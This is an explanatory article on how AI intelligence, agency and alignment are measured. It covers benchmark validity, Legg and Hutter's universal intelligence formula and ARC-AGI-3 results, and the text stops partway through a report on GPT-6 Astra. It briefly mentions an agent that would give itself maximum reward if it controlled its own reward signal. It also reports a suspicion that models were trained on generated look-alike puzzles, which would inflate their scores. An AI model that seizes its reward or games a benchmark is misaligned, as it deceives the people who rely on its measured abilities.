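# Measuring degrees of machine intelligence, agency and alignment with human interests

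## What it means to measure a mind-like property by degrees

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers both to machines and programs that do things for which people would need their minds, and to the field that builds them. People ask of almost every AI system whether it is intelligent, whether it is an agent (something that pursues goals by its own actions), and whether it is aligned (roughly, whether it does what people want and need of it). Researchers who try to measure these three properties mostly ask how much of each a system has, and in what respect, rather than whether it has the property at all. Many of their methods come from psychology, which has long had to measure things that nobody can see directly, such as a person's intelligence or anxiety.

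A robot vacuum cleaner can find its way round an unfamiliar flat, but it can do nothing else. A self-driving car also has one job, but a far harder one, in surroundings that change even when the car is still. A chatbot that can write programs, run them and use the results can draft a contract, fix a spreadsheet and translate a poem, but it cannot clean a floor. Calling all three intelligent, or only the chatbot, leaves out most of these differences. In *What Is an Intelligent System?*, a guide for systems engineers, Molina (2026) suggests judging the car's choice of route by travel time, safety, comfort, fuel and tolls. Other tasks need other measures. The variety of tasks a system can manage also counts, as Molina points out, and is harder to evaluate.

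The usual definition of an agent, which Molina repeats, is anything that can observe its environment and take actions to achieve its goals. The vacuum cleaner, the car and the chatbot all meet this definition, so it does not separate them. It is more useful to compare how detailed a picture of its situation each system builds, how far ahead it plans and how much of the world it can change. The car ranks above the vacuum cleaner on all three. The chatbot is an odd case because it has no body and waits for a typed request, but it may then work through hundreds of steps, and with the right access it can delete a company's files.

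We can't say whether a system is aligned without saying with whom. A self-driving car that brakes late may suit a passenger in a hurry but not the pedestrian in front of it. A vacuum cleaner that sends a floor plan of its owner's flat to the manufacturer may harm her interest in privacy, even though it cleans exactly as she intended. A chatbot that writes fake restaurant reviews on request fits only the wishes of the person typing.

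### Three properties that come apart

Intelligence is how well a system achieves goals or learns new skills across many kinds of task. Agency is the capacity to represent a situation, pursue goals in it and act on it, and a system can be strong at one of these and weak at another. Autonomy, which is easy to confuse with agency, is how far a system acts without human direction or approval, whether because it is able to or because someone allows it to. Alignment is how far a system's behaviour and aims fit the intentions, values or interests of specified people.

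Intelligence, agency, autonomy and alignment can vary separately. A chatbot that loses the ability to run software will do as well as before on a written exam, but it has less agency because it can no longer change anything except what its reader sees. A thermostat has plenty of autonomy, since it runs for years without anyone's approval, but next to no intelligence. If a new law obliges a human driver to confirm every lane change, a self-driving car loses autonomy even though its software hasn't changed. And a more intelligent chatbot in the hands of a fraudster is worse for the victims than a less intelligent one, however well it fits the fraudster's intentions.

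### Difference of degree or difference of kind

Not everyone accepts that minds differ by degree. In a 1984 essay on what he called the space of possible minds, the philosopher Aaron Sloman argued for asking many questions about minds instead of one. Murray Shanahan took up the phrase in a 2018 talk, *The Space of Possible Minds*, and included in that space the minds that have arisen on earth, any extraterrestrial ones, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone might build. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, Sloman (2010) uses the example of a sleepwalker to explain why he distrusts yes-or-no questions about consciousness. Most people agree that someone asleep is unconscious. But a sleepwalker who gets dressed, opens a door and walks downstairs must have seen the clothes, the handle and the stairs, and most people also agree that anyone who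 sees things is conscious. Together, these judgments make the sleepwalker both conscious and unconscious. Sloman proposes asking about the many separate capabilities that different designs make possible, instead of whether a creature or machine is conscious.

Sloman's minds differ in many respects, though, and some of the differences are steps rather than gradations. The fuller sort of introspection needs parts of the system that monitor the rest while it works and keep a lasting, high-level record of what they find, and a design either contains such parts or lacks them. On a looser reading, a program that compares two stored numbers is inspecting its own state, but that reading would make every non-trivial program self-conscious, which hardly anyone means by the term.

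In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) treat consciousness, the having of experiences, as a matter of degree. They offer their propositions "very tentatively". On their view, the quantity of experience could depend on how many copies of a mind exist, how often an experience repeats and how long it lasts. Its quality could also vary. For example, an alert human has a wider scope of awareness than a drowsy mouse, and pains and desires can be weak or strong. They assume that a computer running the right sort of computation could be conscious.

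John Searle denied that assumption, and Bostrom and Shulman name his view among those they reject. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, a language he does not know, and an English rulebook for matching symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions about a story. By following the rules, he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding any of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, since in the room he does everything a computer does when it runs one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the argument as intended to prove conclusively that digital computers can never understand language or think.

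The best-known answer is that the man is only a component, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle replied by imagining that the man memorises the rulebook and works outdoors. The man now contains the whole system but still understands no Chinese. Some defenders say that a subsystem inside him does. Searle found this absurd because, he argued, the subsystem has only rules about which squiggle follows which, and no idea that the story is about hamburgers. The exchange does little to resolve the original disagreement, which is about whether enough structure among the squiggles would amount to such an idea.

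Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He wrote that he understood English fully, French less well, German less still, and Chinese not at all. But he insisted that the computer's understanding is not partial, like his German, but "zero." His critics also accept a scale, but they disagree with him about what a system needs to rise above zero. Searle thought it needs the causal powers of a brain, or powers equal to them.

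No test of behaviour can settle whether Searle's Chinese room understands Chinese, because he designed it so that its answers match a native speaker's. His argument doesn't count against tests of competence. The room answers questions well, so a question-answering test would be correct to give it full marks. Searle also said he had no objection to AI as a tool for studying the mind. His argument applies only when someone treats a high mark as proof of understanding in his sense.

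A property that comes in degrees can still have a threshold that matters. Some thresholds are physical, such as the boiling point of water, and others are chosen, such as the legal limit for alcohol in a driver's blood. Measures of AI mostly need chosen thresholds. A car that handles 99 junctions in 100 safely drives fairly well by some standards but is useless as a taxi, and how much more reliable it must be depends on what passengers and regulators will accept. Bostrom and Shulman also treat consciousness as graded but say that makers of AI owe consideration to a system's welfare if it meets "thresholds for moral status".

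### Ability scores and consciousness

Under the definition Bostrom and Shulman use, a being has moral status if it or its interests matter morally to some degree for its own sake. A high score for intelligence or agency does not establish that a system has this status. Tests of intelligence measure what a system can do, and tests of agency measure how it pursues goals, but neither measures whether doing these things feels like anything to the system. Shanahan asks how consciousness is distributed across the space of possible minds, and there is no agreed answer.

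Bostrom and Shulman are more open than most to the idea of conscious machines, but they still distinguish goal-directed behaviour from well-being. Many current systems show such behaviour, they write, and it is easier to establish than well-being, which would require settling questions about consciousness and finding the zero point that divides happiness from suffering. They also describe how an ordinary learning program controlling a virtual animal with simulated pain sensors could cradle a hurt limb and look for virtual painkillers. It would meet the behavioural criteria that scientists use for pain in animals, while perhaps lacking some internal feature that matters. Moral status may even depend on things outside the system, which no test of the system itself could detect. On Mary Anne Warren's account, which they cite, a pet or a human baby has a higher status than its own capacities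 would give it, because of its relationships with others.

### What a test score can stand for

Even when testing only for intelligence, a tester has only answers and actions to judge by. Most tests of AI are benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-known benchmark, GSM8K, to show how the property, task and scoring rule are linked. The property is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer. Any of these links can fail. If the problems come from an exam that forbids calculators, they will use numbers that are easy to work with, and a good score will not predict how well a model handles large ones. If the rule requires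 a strict answer format, a model may lose marks for layout.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest can't tell a real difference from chance. Some of the reviewers' own judgements are uncertain, since they agreed only moderately on the 46 articles they coded twice, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

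Any single benchmark has faults, so researchers can use many and look for what the results have in common. Statisticians call a property inferred this way, rather than observed directly, a latent variable. If models that do well at algebra also tend to do well at logic and grammar, a shared ability might explain it, but so might something else. Among schoolchildren aged six to sixteen, for example, vocabulary, long division and the long jump all improve together because the children are getting older. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a similar problem in results from a public leaderboard of language models. The dominant factor that the standard method extracted appeared to be a proxy for model size. Kearns's alternative lets size influence ability and ability influence scores, and allows for measurement error in the scores. It fitted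 the results better than the standard method and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than a rival method from computer science, which condenses a model's known benchmark scores into a few summary numbers and predicts new scores from those.

Another mistake is to do arithmetic that a scale doesn't support. An ordinal scale gives only a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from 1 to 10, but where the gap between 3 and 4 need not equal the gap between 8 and 9. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal gaps mean equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary, so 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30. A ratio scale, such as kilograms, also has a true zero. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies these distinctions to AI. A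 leaderboard is ordinal because it shows that one model is better than another, but not by how much, while electricity use is measured on a ratio scale.

Whether marks are only a ranking or have equal steps between them matters when anyone averages them. Suppose graders mark two answers from each of two chatbots from 1 to 5. The first chatbot gets 3 and 3, the second gets 1 and 5, and both average 3. If the marks are only a ranking, the graders could just as well have called the top mark 10, and the second chatbot would then win with an average of 5.5, so the tie depends on which numbers label the ranks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues for ratio scales in AI because psychologists could do without a true zero, since no human has zero ability, but AI needs one. However, its raw data are ordinal marks from 0 to 5, and it relies on the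 common but unproven assumption that ordinal marks with five or more levels can be treated as a stronger kind of scale.

Many reports compare a system with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same tasks. The description matters because "human level" could refer to passers-by or to professors. Even large international school tests such as PISA underrepresent the world's variety of education, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), and claims based on them can be inflated. A baseline also loses most of its usefulness when a test becomes too easy for models and researchers replace it with a harder one. Only about a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed had a human baseline.

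The harness is the software around a model during a test, and it determines what the model sees, remembers and can do. The same model may fail a long calculation when it has to answer at once, but succeed when the harness lets it run a program and try again. A score therefore describes the model and harness together, and testers often change the harness.

### One number or several

A profile gives a separate score for each respect instead of combining them into one number. Suppose two systems take a test with two parts, puzzles and errands, each scored out of 100. System A scores 90 on puzzles and 50 on errands, and System B scores 70 and 80. To get one number for each system, the tester has to decide how much each part counts.

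| Weight on puzzles | Weight on errands | System A | System B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 70 | 75 | B |
| 60% | 40% | 74 | 74 | Tie |
| 80% | 20% | 82 | 72 | A |

Neither system changes between the rows. A third system that scored 95 on puzzles and 85 on errands would beat both under any weights, but the order of A and B depends on the weights. Anyone who sees only the totals cannot tell whether a ranking would change with different weights. Perrier concludes more generally that when one system does better on some tasks and worse on others, a single scale of capability may not exist.

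The same problem arises in social science when measuring poverty or the quality of PhD programmes. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hold that such concepts have too many sides for one metric and need several measures, chosen to suit the purpose. Even one set of test answers can yield different kinds of score. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability in AI testing, contrasts a plain average with an estimate of which skills on a list a model has mastered, and warns that the two are not directly comparable.

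Still, people want a single number, and for good reasons. A buyer has to pick one system, and a profile with twenty entries is hard to act on. Composite indices of AI performance are meant to meet that demand. Their designers must choose which tasks to include and how to weight them, and Molina notes that there is no consensus on these choices.

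## A formula for intelligence across all environments

Makers of composite indices have to choose tasks and weights by judgement. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid that choice by including every task that a computer could simulate and using a mathematical rule to set the weights. After surveying some 70 definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, they defined intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition leaves out reasoning, memory and planning because Legg and Hutter regard these as means of reaching goals, and a machine might reach the same goals by means that humans lack.

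### Agent, environment and reward

In the formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent chooses an action based on everything that has happened so far, and the environment responds with a new observation and reward. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but it has to find out what brings reward, like a dog being trained with treats.

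One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two coins. Each turn, the agent guesses whether the toss will show 0, 1 or 2 heads, and a right guess wins the coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess 1, which wins half the time. If they are heavily biased, 0 or 2 may be a better guess, and an agent that keeps count of the results will eventually switch.

V is the total reward that an agent can expect from one environment. Comparing agents by total reward is difficult because they differ in patience. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 per turn, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to 900. A rule that discounts later rewards would fix in advance how patient an agent ought to be. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing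 such a rule by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. V is then between 0 and 1, and each environment has its own balance of early and late rewards.

### Why simple environments weigh more

A computer can simulate infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight, because any fixed weight, however small, would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give the most weight to the simplest environments, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits these four numbers and continues with 58, but an IQ test would mark 58 as wrong. If simple environments weigh more, an agent that tries simple explanations first will do better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*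 (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

To measure simplicity, Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity, written K. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A trillion zeros in a row have a low complexity, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long string of coin tosses almost always has a high one, since no program much shorter than the string will reproduce it. The complexity of an environment is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that simulates it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, because a bit has two possible values. An environment with a complexity of K bits therefore has a weight of 2 to the power of minus K. The agent's universal intelligence is the sum, over all environments, of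 weight times expected reward:

score of agent = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

Legg and Hutter could use the formula to rank some agents without calculating scores. An agent that acts at random scores low because it misses even the simplest patterns. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low, because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. A basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards scores higher than both. One that also looks two turns ahead scores higher still. In a game about a playground slide, for example, it will give up a small reward for resting at the bottom and climb up to get a larger one on the way down.

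AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest score under the formula. It considers every environment that fits what it has observed, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI. Even if one could, AIXI would not be the best agent for every job, because it starts without any knowledge of our world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, although Google's driving software would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

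Nobody can calculate the score. Proving that a program is the shortest one for its job would require knowing what every shorter program does, but some of those never stop running, and there is no general method for telling which. The sum also has infinitely many terms, and each environment may go on forever. Legg and Hutter called their formula a definition, not a test. They compared it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which nobody can check in full either, though practical tests can approximate it.

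### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Kolmogorov complexity therefore needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program written in its own code, and there are infinitely many of these. An invented example with three environments shows how much the choice can matter.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A earns | Agent B earns |
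|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Third | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Score | | | 0.256 | 0.275 |

Agent B is ahead. Now suppose that another reference machine can describe the first environment in 1 bit and the other two in 3 and 5 bits, as before. The weight of the first environment rises to 0.5, which changes A's score to 0.481 and B's to 0.425. A is now ahead, although neither agent has changed.

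Changing the reference machine has a limited effect on Kolmogorov complexity. Any reference machine can run a translator for another machine's code, so the change adds at most the translator's length to any complexity. A 10-bit translator makes no practical difference to a string with a complexity of a million bits. In the intelligence score, however, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of about 1,000.

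*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a reference machine can be built to favour any policy (a complete rule for how to act) that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing. A universal prior is the set of weights that a reference machine gives to all environments. To favour a policy, the machine puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy and gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. The policy then scores almost as high as any agent can. AIXI can also score near the bottom if the machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to full reward. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

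Leike and Hutter acknowledge that their machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter had already suggested keeping to simple reference machines, and expected that switching between them would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring a short translator to some trusted machine doesn't help much, as Leike and Hutter note, because someone still has to choose the trusted machine. They prove that terrible choices exist, but not that an ordinary programming language is one of them, a question that can be investigated by experiment.

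### Sampling environments at random

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried one such language. BF, created by Urban Müller, has eight symbols, and they added a ninth that produces random values. They generated programs at random and used each as an environment. Each additional bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so short programs come up more often without anyone having to calculate K. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 computing steps in a turn, which also removed those that would never stop. They also ran each program twice, the second time with all rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

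Most of the agents faced 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 turns per program, they ranked as Legg and Veness expected. From lowest to highest, they were the random agent, a program that only tracks the average reward of each action, three increasingly sophisticated versions of Q-learning (a standard method of learning by trial and error), and MC-AIXI (a workable approximation of AIXI). MC-AIXI lost its lead in shorter runs because it learns slowly at first.

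The ranking stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape or the order in which it output observations and rewards. This is only mild evidence against the worry about reference machines, because all the variants were close relatives of BF. Legg and Veness counted BF as a single data point. They were also comparing learning programs whose order they thought they knew beforehand, so the experiment could show that the test was bad but not that it was good.

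### A test that adapts to the examinee

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, wanted a test for people and animals as well as programs, and found other problems with Legg and Hutter's formula besides the reference machine. They estimated that about 16 of the simplest environments carry about 95% of the weight, so all the more complex environments, where something interesting might happen, share the remaining 5%. Many of the simplest are useless for testing, such as one that gives the same reward whatever the agent does. Because rewards are never negative, even an agent that acts at random accumulates them.

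Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replaced K with a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate. It is the length of an environment's program plus the logarithm of the program's longest response time, so slower environments count as more complex. They let rewards range from −1 to 1 and used only environments in which random behaviour earns zero on average. The agent must also always be able to affect its future rewards, so that an early mistake cannot make the rest of the test pointless.

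Their "anytime" test can stop at any moment and still give a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. It starts with the simplest environments and a time slot of around a microsecond. The environments become more complex when the examinee succeeds and simpler when it fails, while the time slots grow until even a slow examinee has time to act. Psychologists already use computerised tests that adapt in a similar way, but these usually estimate a question's difficulty from earlier test-takers' results. The anytime test instead bases difficulty on the complexity of the environment.

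Including time lets an agent cheat by acting at random until it has a good average and then stopping. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore count fewer of an agent's moves the longer it has been idle, so a single lucky move followed by inaction ends up not counting. If an agent makes ten moves in the first five seconds of a ten-second slot and then does nothing, only the first five count.

### The same test for people and a simple program

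Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified version of this test to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning. It did not adapt to the examinee and ignored speed. Each test had seven exercises, each with three to nine cells connected by various moves. Two characters called Good and Evil walked through the cells in a repeating pattern, Good leaving positive rewards and Evil leaving negative ones. The examinee had to work out which character was which and where to go. The people saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull and crossbones would have identified Evil. The exercises allowed 20 to 80 moves each, 350 in total.

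Q-learning scored 0.259 on average and the people 0.237, on a scale where random behaviour earns about zero. The difference was not statistically significant. Both did worse in more complex environments. Complexity correlated with reward at −0.444 for Q-learning and −0.257 for the people, so the complexity measure captured some of the difficulty.

Insa Cabrera (2011) wrote in a master's thesis on the same experiment, *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, that in a good result the gap in scores would match the real gap in intelligence between the examinees. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they concluded that the scores did not represent the real difference between it and humans. By this standard, the test lacked construct validity as a measure of general intelligence.

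Alternatively, the people may really have been no better than Q-learning at what the formula measures. Legg and Hutter raised this possibility in 2007, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input. If so, the formula measures something other than what most people mean by intelligence, at least when simple artificial environments dominate the score.

The experiment is too small to show that people and Q-learning are equally good, and several details favoured the program. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning and used the best, and 350 moves may be too few for people to show their ability. Still, the researchers attributed the result mainly to the choice of environments. Even a complex environment of this kind offers little chance to build on earlier knowledge or to interact with others who react. Legg and Veness, commenting on the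 experiment, suspected that the random patterns suited algorithms better than people.

Earlier results had suggested that tests can fail in this way. In the 1990s Hernández-Orallo developed the C-test, in which people give the next letter in a series such as a, d, g, j. Their scores agreed closely with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. Other researchers then showed that a fairly simple program could do reasonably well on IQ tests. A test can rank people sensibly, or learning programs sensibly, and still fail to place both on the same scale.

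One response was to add other agents to the test. In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) put several learning algorithms together in cooperative and competitive settings to study how the intelligence of the other agents affects a test.

### Reward and computing cost

Some objections would remain even if everyone agreed on a reference machine and a good set of environments. The formula counts only reward, so a lucky agent can outscore a sensible one. In Legg and Hutter's example, a man offers you twenty $10 notes, one after another, and asks "Yes or no?" each time. You soon learn that "yes" gets you the money, but you don't know that he will shoot you if you say "yes" to the thirteenth. Someone who failed to notice the pattern might say "no" and live. Legg and Hutter reply that luck averages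 out over many environments, and that the extra weight on simple ones favours the agent who drew the sensible conclusion.

It is also odd for rewards to come from the environment, since the pain of touching a hot stove arises inside the person. Legg and Hutter agree that a separate goal system, which judges the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly, would be more accurate, but they include it in the environment for convenience. They do not let the agent control its own reward, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs.

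The formula also doesn't account for how much computation an agent uses. An agent that needs a year for each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves in a second. A huge table that lists the right response to every possible history would count as highly intelligent. Leike and Hutter prove something close to this for a version of the measure that discounts later rewards. An agent that has memorised AIXI's moves for a long enough initial period scores almost as high as AIXI, whatever it does afterwards.

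Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. They do count how quickly an agent learns from experience, since a slow learner misses rewards. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that if speed does not matter, blindly trying every possibility might pass for intelligence, and building an intelligent system would seem easier than it is. They offer versions of their test that do and do not take time into account. Legg and Hutter agree that efficiency matters and want AI researchers to get as much intelligence as possible from each unit of computing, but they would report efficiency as a separate number.

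### What later measures kept

The idea of judging a system by what it achieves in many different environments has lasted better than the formula. A survey of how people rate AI systems uses a similar definition of intelligence. François Chollet also values breadth, but he defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. Interactive tests, in which a system must discover the goal by acting, also continue Legg and Hutter's approach, but usually with environments that people designed instead of random programs.

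The single score has had less success, even with some of the people who worked on it. Hernández-Orallo's chapter for the OECD, *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, proposes describing AI systems by 14 abilities, because a system may have some of them without the others.

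## Learning efficiency in unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra

In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed judging intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge it starts with and the experience it gets. Suppose two people play chess equally well, but one took a month to learn and the other took ten years. They would get the same mark on a chess test, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent if both began with the same knowledge. Legg and Hutter's formula also favours fast learners, but it doesn't account for what an agent knew at the outset. Chollet thought prior knowledge mattered because developers can make a system skilled at almost any single task with enough training data or hand-written rules.

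Along with the definition, Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, designed so that nobody could prepare for them. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), solvers need only the "Core Knowledge" that children typically have before the age of four, such as simple counting and the idea of an object. If everyone starts with the knowledge a puzzle requires, differences in score should come from differences in learning.

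The ARC puzzles remained a useful test for about five years. The best entry in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, and the best in 2024 solved 53.5%. A harder set in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. By then, Chollet and Mike Knoop had founded the ARC Prize Foundation to run the tests. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation (2026) suspects that developers had found a way to prepare models for the puzzles, perhaps unintentionally. A model can generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 received a grid of numbers and referred in its reasoning to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

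### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of short computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo the last move, depending on the game. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help, and they contain no words, numbers, pictures of familiar objects or conventions such as green for "go". The first level is a tutorial that can sometimes be passed with random moves. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

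The games test four abilities: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. Suppose a game has a blue square that moves when the player presses a key. Exploration is pressing the other keys to see what they do. Modelling is working out that grey cells block the square and that touching a red cell opens a gap. Goal-setting is deciding, without any hint, that the square probably has to reach the frame in the corner. Planning and execution is finding a route and changing it when something unexpected happens. The score combines all four, so it doesn't show which ability a model struggled with. Finding that out requires looking at how the model played. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* does this using 160 recordings of games and the reasoning behind the moves.

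Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are "semi-private", meaning that ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different, so that practice on the public games helps less.

### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency in actions, meaning moves that affect the game. ARC Prize does not count reasoning steps or the use of software tools. For each completed level, the tester divides a human baseline by the system's number of actions and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 would get 1%. The 1% case is ARC Prize's own example, but it could not happen in an official test, because testers stop a model that has used five times the baseline, so this one would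 be stopped after 50 actions and get nothing.

The foundation squares the ratio so that a system needing twice as many actions as a person gets less than half marks. This is reasonable, but it makes it hard to judge from the percentages how much a system has improved. A system that cuts its actions by 30% on the level above, from 20 to 14, roughly doubles its credit, from 25% to 51%.

The ratio has a ceiling of 1.15, so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate a game's score. The paper's text gives the maximum score for a level as 115%, but its formula squares the ratio after applying the ceiling, which allows 132%. Either way, the extra credit can only make up for slower levels in the same game, because a game's score can't exceed the share of the game that the system has completed.

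Later levels count for more of the score. In a game with five levels, the first counts for one fifteenth, the second for two fifteenths, and so on up to five fifteenths for the last. A player who matches the baseline on four levels but never solves the fifth gets 67%, while one who solves all five with twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. The paper assumes five levels for this example. *Schema* (2026), a paper on one of the harnesses that researchers built for the games, reports 183 levels across the public games, or about seven per game.

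### The people behind the baseline

The foundation paid 486 members of the public $115 to $140 each for a 90-minute session at a test centre in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they solved. Between them they tried 414 candidate games, of which 135 entered the benchmark. Ten people played each of these 135 games, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten solved it completely. Many games had six or more solvers. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

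To set the baseline for a level, the foundation ranks everyone who completed it by number of actions and uses the upper median, which is the third-best result when four or five people finish. It originally used the second-best result. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced the change in April 2026, to make the baseline less sensitive to a single lucky run.

The baseline excludes players who gave up. Suppose four of the ten players finish a level, in 40, 60, 80 and 120 actions. The baseline is 80. If we score all ten by the same rule as a machine, with zero for the six who failed, they average roughly 40% on that level. The actual figure seems to be similar. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from official records of play that the average human tester scored 48%. The baseline is also least certain for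 the late levels, which have the greatest weight, because fewer people reach them.

In an online comment in *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", which means choosing an analysis to get the result one wants. momom2 fairly objects that the foundation defines the human score as 100% instead of measuring it, and that the ceiling hides performance above the human level. momom2 also thinks the metric comes close to a yes-or-no test of whether a system matches the best human. That is less convincing, because the baseline is now a middling performer among the people who finished, and a system that needs 14 actions instead of 10 still gets half the credit. The safest reading of 100% is that a system learned every game about as efficiently as a person who succeeded at it on the first try.

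### From under 1% to 99.9%

At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. Newer models scored no higher that spring; ARC Prize measured OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 translated some games into algebraic notation, which no earlier model had done in these tests.

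OpenAI was puzzled by the low score of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved old problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. Its researchers read the model's attempts and found two causes in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to interpret the game again every time from only a list of past moves and its own brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters.

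OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, compaction, summarises a conversation that gets too long instead of cutting off its beginning. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that harnesses made for the benchmark are not allowed, but general settings available to every customer are fair.

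OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports tests on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize tested each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

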